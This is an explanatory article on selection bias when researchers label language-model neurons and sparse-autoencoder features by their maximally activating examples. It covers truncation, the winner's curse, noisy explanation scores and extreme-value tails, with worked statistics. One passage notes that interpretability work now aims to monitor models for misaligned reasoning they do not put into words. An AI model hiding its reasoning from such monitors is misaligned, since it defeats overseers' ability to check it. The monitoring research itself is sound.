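# Selection bias in explaining model features through their maximally activating examples

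## How do top examples become an explanation of a feature?

In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, researchers try to explain how a neural network works by studying its internal parts. A language model has a very large number of these parts, which form during training and have no labels. To find out what a part does, researchers commonly run the network on a large collection of text or images, select the inputs that activate the part most strongly, and look for what those inputs share. These inputs are the part's *top examples*, or maximally activating examples. If they are all passages in Arabic, researchers label the part an "Arabic script" detector.

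Top examples are chosen for being extreme, so they can be a poor guide to ordinary cases. Statisticians call it selection bias when the rule for picking cases makes a sample look different from the population it came from. Picking examples by how strongly they activate a part of the model is one such rule. Researchers also choose which dataset to search, and they often choose which parts to write about by how well the explanations scored. Those choices can also mislead, and the remedies differ.

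### Neurons, directions and SAE features

A language model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A *unit* is anything inside the model that gives one number per input, and that number is its *activation*.

The simplest unit is a neuron. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a single computational unit, in the middle of an MLP block (the stage of a layer that processes each token separately), that outputs one number. A *direction* is more general. Its value is a weighted sum of all the neurons' activations, with a fixed weight for each neuron. A neuron is the direction that gives itself a weight of one and every other neuron a weight of zero.

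Researchers turned to directions because single neurons often seemed to do several jobs. In the small language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, one neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The field calls such a neuron polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network keeps track of more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. Its encoder computes the activation of feature *i* from the model's vector **x** in one line:

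f_i(**x**) = ReLU(W_e(**x** − **b**_d) + **b**_e)_i

Here W_e is a matrix of learned weights with one row per feature, **b**_d and **b**_e are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds **x** by multiplying each feature's direction by its activation and adding the results. In most recent work, *feature* means one output of an SAE. More loosely, it means any unit that researchers think represents some property of the input.

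Most SAE features are zero on most tokens because of the training objective. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE to rebuild **x** accurately, with a penalty on the sum of all activations. If a feature would improve the reconstruction at some token by less than it would add to the penalty, training pushes its value below zero there and the ReLU sets it to zero. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs with 131,000 features, of which about 30 to 66 were nonzero at a typical token, depending on the layer. If 50 are nonzero, the average feature fires on about one token in 2,600.

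A unit's *activation distribution* describes how its activations are spread over all the inputs in a given dataset. For an SAE feature, it has a huge spike at zero and a thin stretch of positive values. Top examples come from the far end of that stretch, called the *tail*. The distribution depends on the dataset. When Paulo and colleagues ran a 131,000-feature SAE over ten million tokens of web text, 15 percent of the features in an average layer never fired. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, only 1 percent never fired.

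### From a corpus to a sentence

Nobody can read examples for millions of features by hand, so researchers now use language models to do it. They usually call this *automated interpretation*, and Paulo and colleagues' version illustrates its scale.

They first ran the models under study on ten million tokens, in passages of 256 tokens, and recorded the activations of the SAE features. For each feature they then chose 40 examples of 32 tokens each, in which the activating token could appear at any position.

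A researcher choosing examples of a feature can take the 40 with the strongest activations, draw 40 at random from all the places where the feature fired, or take a fixed number from each band of the activation distribution. Paulo and colleagues' standard prompt follows Bricken and colleagues in drawing from across the distribution, and they found that the choice of examples changes the explanation. If a feature fires once per 2,600 tokens, somebody reading random 32-token excerpts would go through about eighty for each one in which it was active. This sparsity makes it necessary to sample only from active examples, but not only from the strongest ones.

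Next, a language model called the explainer (here Llama 3.1 70B) receives the excerpts with the active tokens marked and their activations listed underneath. One demonstration in the prompt marks the phrase "over the moon" and gives its three words activations of 5, 6 and 9. The explainer is told to describe briefly what the examples have in common and that it may ignore uninformative ones. Both instructions favour a single tidy pattern. For a feature that fired on "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", the explainer wrote that the feature marks prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. Explaining a million features would cost about $200.

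An explanation of this kind describes when a unit fires, but may not describe how the unit then affects the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote one of the Gospels. The neuron's automated description does not refer to that name.

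### Four ways to score an explanation

In the last step, a second model, the scorer, tests the explanation by using it to predict something about the feature's activations without seeing them. Later sections use four scores.

*Simulation* is the oldest of these scoring methods. The scorer reads some passages and predicts how strongly the unit fires at each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear match. The passages usually mix top examples with random text, which is called "top-and-random". Neurons have tended to score low. Those in one layer of GPT-2 XL averaged 0.147, according to Bau Lab's course page *Automated Interpretability*. Simulation is also expensive, because the scorer has to predict a number for each token. Paulo and colleagues estimate that the token-by-token version costs $18,700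 per 100,000 features with Llama 70B as the scorer.

*Detection* requires less of the scorer, which reads whole passages and says whether each one activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages that did, ten from each tenth of the activation distribution, and 100 that did not. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5. Their pipeline's explanations reached a median of 0.74, against 0.51 for explanations assigned to features at random. The cost falls to $588 per 100,000 features.

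*Fuzzing* is detection at the level of tokens. Each passage has some tokens already marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are in the right place. If the explanation is "words related to American football positions", a mark on "tight end" is right, and marks on "about" and "men" in a sentence about line coaches are wrong. The median fuzzing score was 0.76, at a cost of $676 per 100,000 features.

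*Purity* is the share of the inputs activating a unit that fit the explanation. A unit with high purity fires for the named property and little else. Bricken and colleagues measured much the same thing and called it specificity. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the tokens in their data but 81 percent of the tokens on which one feature fired. Purity does not measure sensitivity, the share of cases of the property that activate the unit. The Arabic feature, for example, missed some Arabic tokens that other features picked up.

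### Why researchers read the top of the list

The practice of explaining units by their top examples is older than language models. Researchers first interpreted deep networks through their neurons, and Tigges and colleagues trace this approach to work on vision by Le and colleagues (2012), Zeiler and Fergus (2014), Bau and colleagues (2017) and Olah and colleagues (2017). These researchers found neurons that closely matched recognisable concepts, and looking at the strongest responses was a natural way to find them. Zeiler and Fergus, for instance, illustrated each unit with the nine image patches that activated it most.

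*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) extended this practice to text and automated it. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron was active, wrote a short explanation, and then used that explanation to simulate the neuron. The project's credits include a "top activations pipeline". The project covered 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) described it as the largest effort of its kind at the time. Later that year, Bricken and colleagues wrote that focusing on top examples had been a weakness of their own earlier work, and had their human rater judge samples from the whole range of activations instead. This was laborious, and the rater got through 162 features and neurons.

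The practice has lasted partly because top examples are easy to find and easy to read. Finding them takes one pass over the corpus and a short running list per unit, with no need to store or model the rest of the distribution. Paulo and colleagues describe giving top examples extra weight in scoring as a cheap way to get a steadier estimate from few passages, though with some bias. Strong examples also tend to resemble one another, so a person can often name the pattern in seconds, while random examples from the same feature may show no clear pattern.

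### What researchers use in late 2026

Labelling every feature of a model is no longer the main ambition of interpretability research. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic used to focus on fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they do not put into words. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025).

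Some newer tools do not use lists of examples, so they do not select examples by how strongly they activate a feature. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe a single internal vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from that description. The Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) refine in *Circuits Updates*, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

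The selection problem arises for SAE features, which Shone and Dunlap still count among the foundations of most current tools, and for neurons, which are attracting renewed interest. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), estimates that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. By the most generous measure in the 2023 project, about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenges the optimistic picture with the finding that larger models need more neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly intact. Researchers still use top examples to study neurons. When Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked for neurons that could detect harmful text or steer a model,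 they used top-activating passages, automated descriptions and lens readouts to choose them.

### Two questions about the same feature

Top examples directly show what activates a feature most strongly, but they don't directly show what it usually responds to. For Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature, 98 percent of tokens were Arabic script where activation was above 5, compared with 25 percent where the feature was barely active. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that responds more weakly to sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. He notes that the share of neurons with "one job" depends heavily on how weak an activation one counts.

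There is a reasonable case for focusing mainly on strong activations. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output grows roughly in proportion to its activation, so mistakes about strong activations matter more than mistakes about weak ones. Tigges and colleagues found something similar in a modern model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in its expert layers raised the model's loss, its error in predicting text, by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from values above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

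Strong activations are a far larger group than top examples. The highest 3 percent of a neuron's values over ten million tokens is 300,000 tokens, so a list of the top 40 covers about one in 7,500 of them. The average SAE feature in the 131,000-feature dictionaries fires about 3,800 times in the same corpus, so 40 examples with one firing each would cover about 1 percent of its activations. Even someone who cares only about strong activations is therefore generalising from the few strongest to the rest.

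## What does selecting the largest activations change?

A feature's strongest activations can mislead readers about the rest in at least two ways. The inputs that produce them may differ in kind from those that activate the feature more weakly, an effect called *truncation* because the reader sees only examples above a high cut-off. They may also be inputs where other things raised the activation alongside the concept, so readers attribute the whole activation to the concept. This is a form of the *winner's curse*, the overestimate that results from using the same noisy measurement both to pick a case and to describe it. The winner's curse also occurs when researchers choose which features to write about by how well the explanations scored.

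### Truncation

Truncation needs no noise at all. Suppose that a feature fires 100,000 times in some corpus (the numbers are invented). In 99,000 of those cases the text shows pattern A, and the activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. In the other 1,000 it shows pattern B, and the activations are exponential with a mean of 3. In an exponential distribution with mean *m*, a share e^(−t/m) of the values lies above a threshold *t*, so the expected number of firings above *t* is

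99,000 e^(−t) + 1,000 e^(−t/3)

The first term counts A and the second counts B. Both shrink as *t* rises, but A's term shrinks much faster. At *t* = 12 the terms are 0.6 and 18.3, so about 19 firings remain and about 97 percent of them are B.

| Activation above | Expected number of firings | Share that are pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 3.6 | 3,006 | 10% |
| 5 | 856 | 22% |
| 6.9 | 200 | 50% |
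| 10 | 40 | 89% |
| 12 | 19 | 97% |

Someone who reads the top 40 examples will see B in about 36 of them and will reasonably label the feature "B", although that label fits only 1 in 100 of the feature's firings. Better measurement would not help, because every activation in this example is already exact. A larger corpus would not help either, because the top 40 would then come from even further into the upper tail of the activations.

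Weighting firings by strength, on the grounds that weak activations matter less, raises B's share only to 3 percent, or 3,000 of the 102,000 units of summed activation. That is the right weighting if a feature's effect on the output grows in proportion to its activation, as it roughly does in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model. Squared activation is closer to what an SAE's reconstruction would lose without the feature. The mean square of an exponential distribution with mean *m* is 2*m*², so the summed squares are 198,000 for A and 18,000 for B, and B's share is 8 percent. Even among the strongest 3 percent of firings, nine-tenths are A. B would be the right label only if activations below about 7 had no effect on the later parts of the model. That is possible, but testing it would take an experiment on the model, because a list of examples doesn't show how the later parts respond.

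The size of the distortion depends on how far B's tail extends beyond A's. If B's mean were 1.5 instead of 3, B would make up only about 16 percent of the top 19. Normal distributions can produce the distortion too. Suppose A and B are normal with the same spread, B's mean is two standard deviations above A's, and B is again 1 percent of cases. Among inputs five standard deviations above A's mean, 97 percent would be B.

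Normal curves are worth considering because *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) found roughly normal curves in several language models. The paper ran labelled text, such as news articles sorted by topic, through each model and plotted a neuron's activations separately for each topic. In the neurons it ranked as most relevant, the curves for different topics were centred at different activation levels and had limited overlap. One Llama neuron, which the paper associates mainly with science and technology, responded to articles about microprocessors near the middle of its range. Articles near the upper end mixed technology with business, such as pricing plans for Wi-Fi hotspots, so the top examples would tilt a reader towards business.

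Haider and colleagues' evidence for the normal shape is weaker in the tail than in the middle. They count a neuron as practically normal if its cumulative distribution is always within 10 percentage points of the normal one, a test too loose to detect anything unusual in the top 1 percent. Kurtosis, a measure that rises when extreme values are common, averaged between 3.2 and 4.0 across their datasets, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. The curves separate neatly for the neurons at the top of their ranking but overlap more for those further down. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) describes a neuron's different categories as overlapping across the whole range of activation, though the higher segments are more uniform. Similarly, both of the A/B feature's patterns occur at every activation level, but the top of the list is almost entirely one pattern.

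*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50 that closely matches the A/B example. It responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Oikarinen and Weng also measured how much the strongest inputs matter by switching off each neuron in turn and recording how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image in the ImageNet validation set. The 15 images that activated a neuron most, the number used by the labelling method MILAN, accounted for 0.258 percent of the neuron's total effect on average. The top 100 accounted for 1.522 percent. These images each had roughly eight times the effect of an average image, so there is good reason to study strong activations. But they are a tiny share of the dataset, and even the top tenth of all images accounted for only 31 percent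 of the effect.

That result may not carry over to language models. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron's influence there is much more concentrated in its extreme values. Within ResNet-50, the concentration rises with depth. The top 15 images had about twice their proportional share of the effect in the first layer and more than ten times their share in the last group of layers.

A feature's strongest examples often cover only a narrow part of what activates it. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, show a feature from a news classifier whose strongest examples all concern nuclear weapons. Its weaker examples concern international conflict more broadly, such as sending troops to Afghanistan. Another feature's top examples make it look like a Space Shuttle detector, but at lower activations it also fires on the Huygens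 probe, on Star Trek, and on the word "shuttled" in a passage unrelated to space. A label based on top examples would be too narrow for the first feature, and for the second it would miss both a broader theme and what looks like an accident of spelling.

Looking only at the largest activations can also hide a fault in the model. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a classifier that had learned a known bias. The bias was not apparent in the examples that activated the relevant output most strongly, but it was in examples from the middle of the range. Some of these mid-range examples also broke the spurious pattern, and further training on such examples improved the model's performance on the groups the bias had harmed.

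Sparsity limits how often a feature fires, but not how many kinds of input it fires on. Given a large enough corpus, the A/B feature could be as sparse as anyone likes. Sparsity therefore doesn't support the usual defence of top examples, set out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), that SAE features are sparse and so each should respond to only one pattern. If each did, truncation would do little harm, because the strongest activations would show the same pattern as the others. But the examples are supposed to help establish whether a feature has one pattern, so assuming that it does cannot justify a particular choice of examples.

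Some researchers use *activation maximisation*, in which they construct an artificial image by gradient descent to activate a neuron as strongly as possible, beyond what any image in a dataset achieves. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that nobody should treat such an image as representative of the neuron. The result varies with the starting point and the exact objective, and for one well-known neuron the images suggest cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. Choosing the top examples from a dataset is a milder form of the same selection, because those inputs do occur.

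### The winner's curse within an activation

So far each firing has belonged to one pattern or another. Real activations usually have several causes at once. A feature that responds to a concept may also get a push from the topic of the document, its formatting, or the words just before. Write the activation as

a = s + e

where *s* is what the concept contributes and *e* is what everything else in the context contributes. Measure all three from their averages, and assume for now that *s* and *e* are independent and normally distributed. An observer who sees only *a* wants to know how much of it to credit to the concept.

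Define λ = var(s) / (var(s) + var(e)), the concept's share of the variance. Now consider the difference s − λa. Its covariance with *a* is var(s) − λ(var(s) + var(e)), which is zero by the definition of λ. When two quantities are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent, so learning *a* reveals nothing about the difference, and its average stays at zero. Therefore

E[s | a] = λa

If the concept and the rest of the context vary equally, λ is one half, so on average half of an extreme activation comes from the rest of the context.

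This happens because two fairly unusual events can occur together much more often than one extremely unusual event. Suppose *s* and *e* each have a standard deviation of 1, and consider inputs with an activation of 6. The concept could reach 6 by itself, but a normal variable gets that high only about once in a billion draws. Both *s* and *e* exceed 3 about once in 550,000 draws. Most inputs near the top of the list therefore have high values of both.

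A related result is *regression to the mean*. If an input with activation *a* keeps the same concept but gets a new context drawn at random, the new *e* averages zero, so the expected activation is λa, which is closer to the average than *a*. The expected drop comes from losing the unusually favourable context that put the input on the list, not from any weakening of the concept.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study a one-layer model in which they can trace the separate inputs that add up to determine whether each feature fires. The features come from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input. One feature fires strongly only on newline tokens. Part of its input comes from the current token, and part comes through attention from earlier words and symbols typical of code, such as "public".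 Contributions from the token's position almost cancel out. On spaces and other whitespace, the feature receives about as much input through attention as it does on newlines, but the direct contribution from those tokens is so negative that the feature rarely fires.

All of this feature's top 50 activations occur in repeated declaration blocks, which are common in languages such as Java and C#. The token's own contribution is the same for every newline, so differences in activation between newlines must come almost entirely from the input through attention. If a researcher takes "newline" as the concept, *s* does not vary and λ is zero among newlines, so the ranking by activation is a ranking by context. The top 50 are a good guide to which contexts activate the feature most strongly, but they don't reliably show how much of that context it needs to activate.

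Both assumptions behind the formula can fail. Concept and context are rarely independent in real text. For example, newlines and declarations tend to occur together. If concept and context have covariance *c*, the formula for λ becomes (var(s) + c) / (var(s) + var(e) + 2c). With equal variances, λ is still one half, so correlation alone does not increase the concept's share.

Heavy tails make more difference. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves a result about selecting on the sum of a signal and an independent error. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning roughly that extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution, and the signal's tail is sufficiently lighter, then the expected signal among the selected cases falls back to its ordinary average as the threshold rises. The very top examples would then contain no more of the concept, on average, than random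 inputs do, because a huge *a* is more likely to come from a huge *e* than from the concept. The normal formula would still attribute a fixed share of the activation to the concept. If instead the concept has the heavy tail and the context does not, nearly all of an extreme activation comes from the concept, and top examples are better than the formula suggests. Which case applies has to be checked for each feature, and a list of top examples does not contain enough information to check it.

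### Where the comparison with auctions fails

The winner's curse gets its name from auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain value, the highest bid tends to come from the company that most overestimated the field's value. Geneticists have the same problem when they scan many gene variants and report the ones with the largest estimated effects. When another team measures those variants in new people, the effects are usually smaller.

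A neural network gives the same activation each time it processes the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences. If a researcher runs the top 40 examples again, their activations will not shrink the way they would tend to if measurement error had inflated them. Repeating the measurement therefore cannot show whether the winner's curse is present.

The uncertain step is inferring the concept from the activation. To see regression to the mean, a researcher must change the context while keeping the concept the same. Kerrigan and colleagues came across an accidental case of this when five doctoral students tried their tool, which displays short snippets around the most active token and lets users test their own text. A user who copied a snippet into the test box without the surrounding text could get different activations, because tokens outside the snippet had also influenced the original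 ones. This illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure it, because Kerrigan and colleagues do not report how large the changes were or whether the activations usually fell.

Another difference from auctions is that the boundary between *s* and *e* depends on the proposed explanation, whereas an oil field's value doesn't depend on any bidder's opinion. For the newline feature, the explanation "newlines" leaves all the input from surrounding code in *e*. If the researcher changes the explanation to "newlines in code", much of that input moves into *s* and λ rises, though the network hasn't changed. So λ describes a feature, an explanation and a dataset together. Unlike an overbid, *e* is not a mistake, and the model's computation may require it at that point in the text.

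Some of a feature's activation may also be useless. Turner, Wu and Batson found large connections inside their model that never help its predictions, which they attribute to the model fitting many connections into a small internal space. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, a sequence that never occurs in the training data. When such connections feed into a feature, they could add to its activation for reasons that no sensible explanation would include.

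### Choosing features by a noisy score

The comparison with auctions works much better for scores. A detection score varies somewhat with the sample of passages used to compute it. Suppose an explanation classifies 74 percent of all passages correctly, which was the median in Paulo and colleagues' study. Its score on 200 passages will typically be within about 3 percentage points of that figure, since the standard error is √(0.74 × 0.26 / 200) = 0.031. Now suppose a researcher has 100 explanations that are all equally accurate, scores each on a separate sample of 200 passages, and presents the best. The expected maximum of 100 independent normal draws is about 2.5 standard deviations above their mean, so the best score will be around 0.82. The apparent advantage is due entirely to luck, and the same explanation would score 0.74 on average on new passages.

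Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, analyse the same situation for companies that test several versions of a product and launch the best performer. The general result follows from an inequality. If μ̂₁ and μ̂₂ are unbiased estimates of the true values μ₁ and μ₂, then

E[max(μ̂₁, μ̂₂)] ≥ max(μ₁, μ₂)

Selecting the largest estimates favors those that err upwards, so the errors no longer cancel. When two options are equally good and their estimates have the same standard error, the higher estimate is too high by 0.56 standard errors on average.

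Berman and colleagues also distinguish the *selective* winner's curse from the *global* winner's curse. For example, a chosen explanation might score 0.82 but have a true accuracy of 0.74, while the best explanation in the pool has a true accuracy of 0.78. The selective curse is the gap between the score and the chosen explanation's true accuracy, here 0.08. The global curse is the gap between the score and the best available accuracy, here 0.04. The difference between the two curses, also 0.04, is the *regret*, or the accuracy lost by picking the wrong explanation. Researchers publishing a claim about one feature should worry about the selective curse, while those who only want the best available feature for a monitoring tool care about regret and can tolerate an inflated score if it still leads them to the right feature.

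Scores based on little data are more likely to end up at the extremes. Hoff and Tokdar (2025), in *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*, model each group's average as having a variance of ψ²/n, where ψ² is the variance between individuals and *n* is the number sampled. In one of their examples, a county looks for an underperforming school by testing some students from each. A school with few tested students has a noisier average, so it can more easily look exceptional. The ordinary confidence interval for whichever school stands out will also miss that school's true average more often than its stated error rate implies.

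The same thing can happen to rare features. Kerrigan and colleagues' tool can rank an SAE's 6,144 features by the classifier's error rate on the articles that activate each one. Suppose the classifier errs on 10 percent of articles and no feature is related to its errors. If every feature fired on just ten articles, about ten features would show an error rate of 50 percent or more by chance and would fill the top of the ranking. If every feature fired on 1,000 articles, probably none would exceed 15 percent. The tool displays how often each feature fires, so a careful user can spot the problem, but the ranking does not correct for it.

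Testing on fresh data does not reveal every problem with selecting features by score. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concerns models in which a few enormous internal values dominate the vectors that an SAE reconstructs. Most of the variation then lies along a single direction, the first principal component. Researchers often rank features by how much the model's behaviour changes when they remove each one, and features that reconstruct this dominant direction rank highly. Many of those features do not reappear when researchers retrain the SAE with a different random seed. The effect of removing them is real and would probably be just as large on new text, so the problem shows only when someone looks for the same features in a second SAE. In the affected models, letting the dominant direction bypass the SAE made the top-ranked features more reproducible.

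## How do the largest activations depend on the amount of data?

A researcher who searches more text for a feature's top examples will usually find larger activations. How much larger depends on the shape of the tail of the feature's activation distribution. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and other rare values, describes the shapes a tail can take. Engineers use it to plan for events more extreme than any they have recorded. *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values* (Coles, 2001) gives the example of a sea wall that must last 100 years when only ten years of sea-level data exist.

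### Three kinds of tail

Suppose we take *n* independent draws from one distribution, and F(z) is the probability that a single draw is at most z. The largest draw is at most z only if all of them are, which has probability F(z)ⁿ. For any z below the distribution's upper limit, that probability shrinks to zero as *n* grows, so the maximum climbs toward that limit. To get a distribution that stabilizes as *n* grows, statisticians subtract one number from the maximum and divide by another, both of which can depend on *n*, just as the central limit theorem rescales sums.

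If the distribution of the rescaled maximum converges as the amount of data grows, and the limit is not a single point, then the limit belongs to one of three families: Weibull, Gumbel or Fréchet. *On Tail Decay Rate Estimation of Loss Function Distributions* (2023) credits Fisher and Tippett with identifying the three families in 1928 and Gnedenko with giving a rigorous proof in 1943.

A later result, from Balkema and de Haan in 1974 and Pickands in 1975, covers every value above a high threshold *u*, so it uses more of the data than the maximum alone. Under the same conditions, the excess over *u* approximately follows a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

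P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and the *shape parameter* ξ sets the kind of tail. If ξ is negative, values cannot exceed u + σ/|ξ|, and the maximum is of the Weibull type. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail, and the maximum is of the Gumbel type. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with exponent 1/ξ, and the maximum is of the Fréchet type. Multiplying all of a feature's activations by ten would multiply σ by ten and leave ξ unchanged.

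The table gives the expected maximum for four textbook distributions.

| Distribution | ξ | Expected maximum of 10⁶ draws | Expected maximum of 10⁹ draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | −1 | 0.999999 | 0.999999999 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0 | 14.4 | 21.3 |
| Power law, exponent 2, minimum 1 | 1/2 | 1,772 | 56,050 |

The exponential row can be derived by treating the *n* draws as the lifetimes of *n* light bulbs, with mean 1. While *k* bulbs are burning, the average wait for the next failure is 1/*k*, so the last bulb fails after 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* on average, which is close to ln *n* + 0.577. A thousand times more draws therefore add ln 1000, or about 6.9, whatever the starting *n*. For the power law, the chance of exceeding *x* is 1/*x*², so on average one draw in *n* exceeds √*n*. A thousand times more draws multiply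 the maximum by √1000, or about 32.

A feature in the 131,000-feature SAEs described earlier fires on average once per 2,600 tokens. At that rate, observing a million firings takes 2.6 billion tokens, and observing a billion takes 2.6 trillion.

### Why "top 20" has no fixed meaning

A feature's top 20 activations are the strongest 1 in 50,000 in a corpus where it fires a million times, and the strongest 1 in 50 million in a corpus where it fires a billion times. With the exponential tail, the twentieth-largest activation in the larger corpus would be about 17.8, well above the expected maximum of 14.4 in the smaller one.

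The two lists would also share almost no examples. Suppose the smaller corpus is a random thousandth of the larger. Each of the larger corpus's top 20 examples then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the smaller corpus, so the lists share 0.02 examples on average. This average is the same for any tail shape because it depends only on how the examples rank.

New examples do no harm if they show the same pattern as the old ones, which depends on how the tails of the patterns' activation distributions compare. In the A/B feature, the rare pattern B has the longer exponential tail, so it would supply about 3 of the top 20 examples after 1,000 firings, 10 after 10,000 and 19 after 100,000. Two researchers could apply the same procedure to the same feature and kind of text, yet label the feature differently because one had a hundred times more data.

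Power-law tails can behave differently. Suppose both patterns have exponent 2, B is again 1 percent of firings, and B's activations are three times as large as A's. The chance of exceeding a high threshold *x* is then 1/*x*² for A and 9/*x*² for B. Their ratio does not depend on *x*, so B makes up about 8 percent of the top activations however large the corpus gets. The strongest activations still grow much faster than in the exponential case, so a rapidly rising maximum does not by itself mean that the label will change.

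The number of tokens searched is only a rough guide to the number of firings, which Paulo and colleagues found also varies with the kind of text. Firings are also not independent, because activations on neighbouring tokens, or in copies of the same boilerplate, tend to be high together. A million firings may therefore contain far fewer than a million separate chances of a new maximum. Taking only the largest activation from each document would reduce this problem. Hydrologists often work with annual maxima for the same reason.

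### What is known about real features

No published study appears to have measured the tail shape of SAE features' activation distributions, so nobody can yet say which row of the table is closest to a typical feature. The available evidence is about other units or other parts of the distribution.

The closest measurements are for neurons in image networks. *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli* (2016) fitted generalized Pareto distributions to single-neuron responses in each of a network's last seven layers. The average tail index tended to rise with depth across the four convolutional layers in this group, apart from a slight drop between the second and third. The kurtosis results were consistent with this trend. If SAE features vary in the same way, no single tail shape will fit all of a model's features.

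*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) provides indirect evidence from SAEs before training. To predict how many features would never fire, Simon et al. estimated the largest value that each feature's input would reach over 100,000 samples. Assuming a normal distribution, this was about 4.26 standard deviations above the mean. In some of the layers they tested, fewer features were dead than this predicted. They explain that the activations there had heavier tails, so an occasional extreme value switched on a feature that the normal formula had counted as dead. However, these features had random weights, and training could make the tails heavier or lighter.

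Researchers who build artificial test data for SAEs have to assume a distribution for feature strengths. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) draws each active feature's strength from a normal distribution and replaces negative values with zero. This distribution has a light tail, so a thousand times more data raises the maximum by only about 1.2 standard deviations. Because the distribution is a modelling choice, it isn't evidence that trained features behave this way.

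*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports anecdotally that the distribution of a feature's activations often has several peaks, especially in early layers. *ContextBench* (2025) included five features with two peaks in its hand-picked set of 205, because other researchers had described such features as particularly high quality. A second peak at high activations could reflect a separate pattern. If so, fitting the tail from a threshold below that peak would mix two populations of activations, while fitting it from above the peak would describe only the stronger population.

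Every feature's activation has an upper limit, because a model with a finite vocabulary and context length can receive only finitely many inputs. But that limit may be far above any activation seen in a real corpus, and within the observed range the tail can still look exponential or like a power law.

### Crowding just above a cut-off

Any list of top examples has an activation cut-off, even if the researcher chose only the number of examples and the cut-off followed from the data. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines how a cut-off affects the sample, treating the selection of examples as a choice of which distribution of inputs to show people. Let *p* be the distribution of natural images, s(x) the feature's activation on image *x*, and *m* the cut-off. A hard threshold leaves *p* unchanged where s(x) is above *m* and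 removes everything below.

Their first concern is the *boundary mass*, the share of the kept examples whose activation is within a small margin δ of the cut-off. If *f* is the density of activations, then for small δ

boundary mass ≈ h(m) δ, where h(m) = f(m) / P(s > m)

The quantity h(m) is the *hazard rate*. In survival statistics, it is the death rate at age *m* among people who have reached that age. Here it is the density of activations at the threshold *m* among examples whose activations are at least *m*.

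For an exponential tail with mean 1, the hazard rate is 1 at every threshold, so half of the examples above any cut-off are within 0.69 of it. The top 20 of a million firings would start at about 10.8, and about ten of them would be below 11.5. In a normal tail, the hazard rate rises with the threshold, so the examples above a higher cut-off are packed closer to it. For a power law with exponent 2, the hazard rate at threshold *m* is 2/*m*, which falls as *m* rises, and half of the examples are more than 1.4 times the cut-off. Zhou and colleagues write that hard thresholds tend to pick "just-barely-activated" examples. This is true relative to the cut-off, but an activation of 11 is still eleven times the exponential feature's mean.

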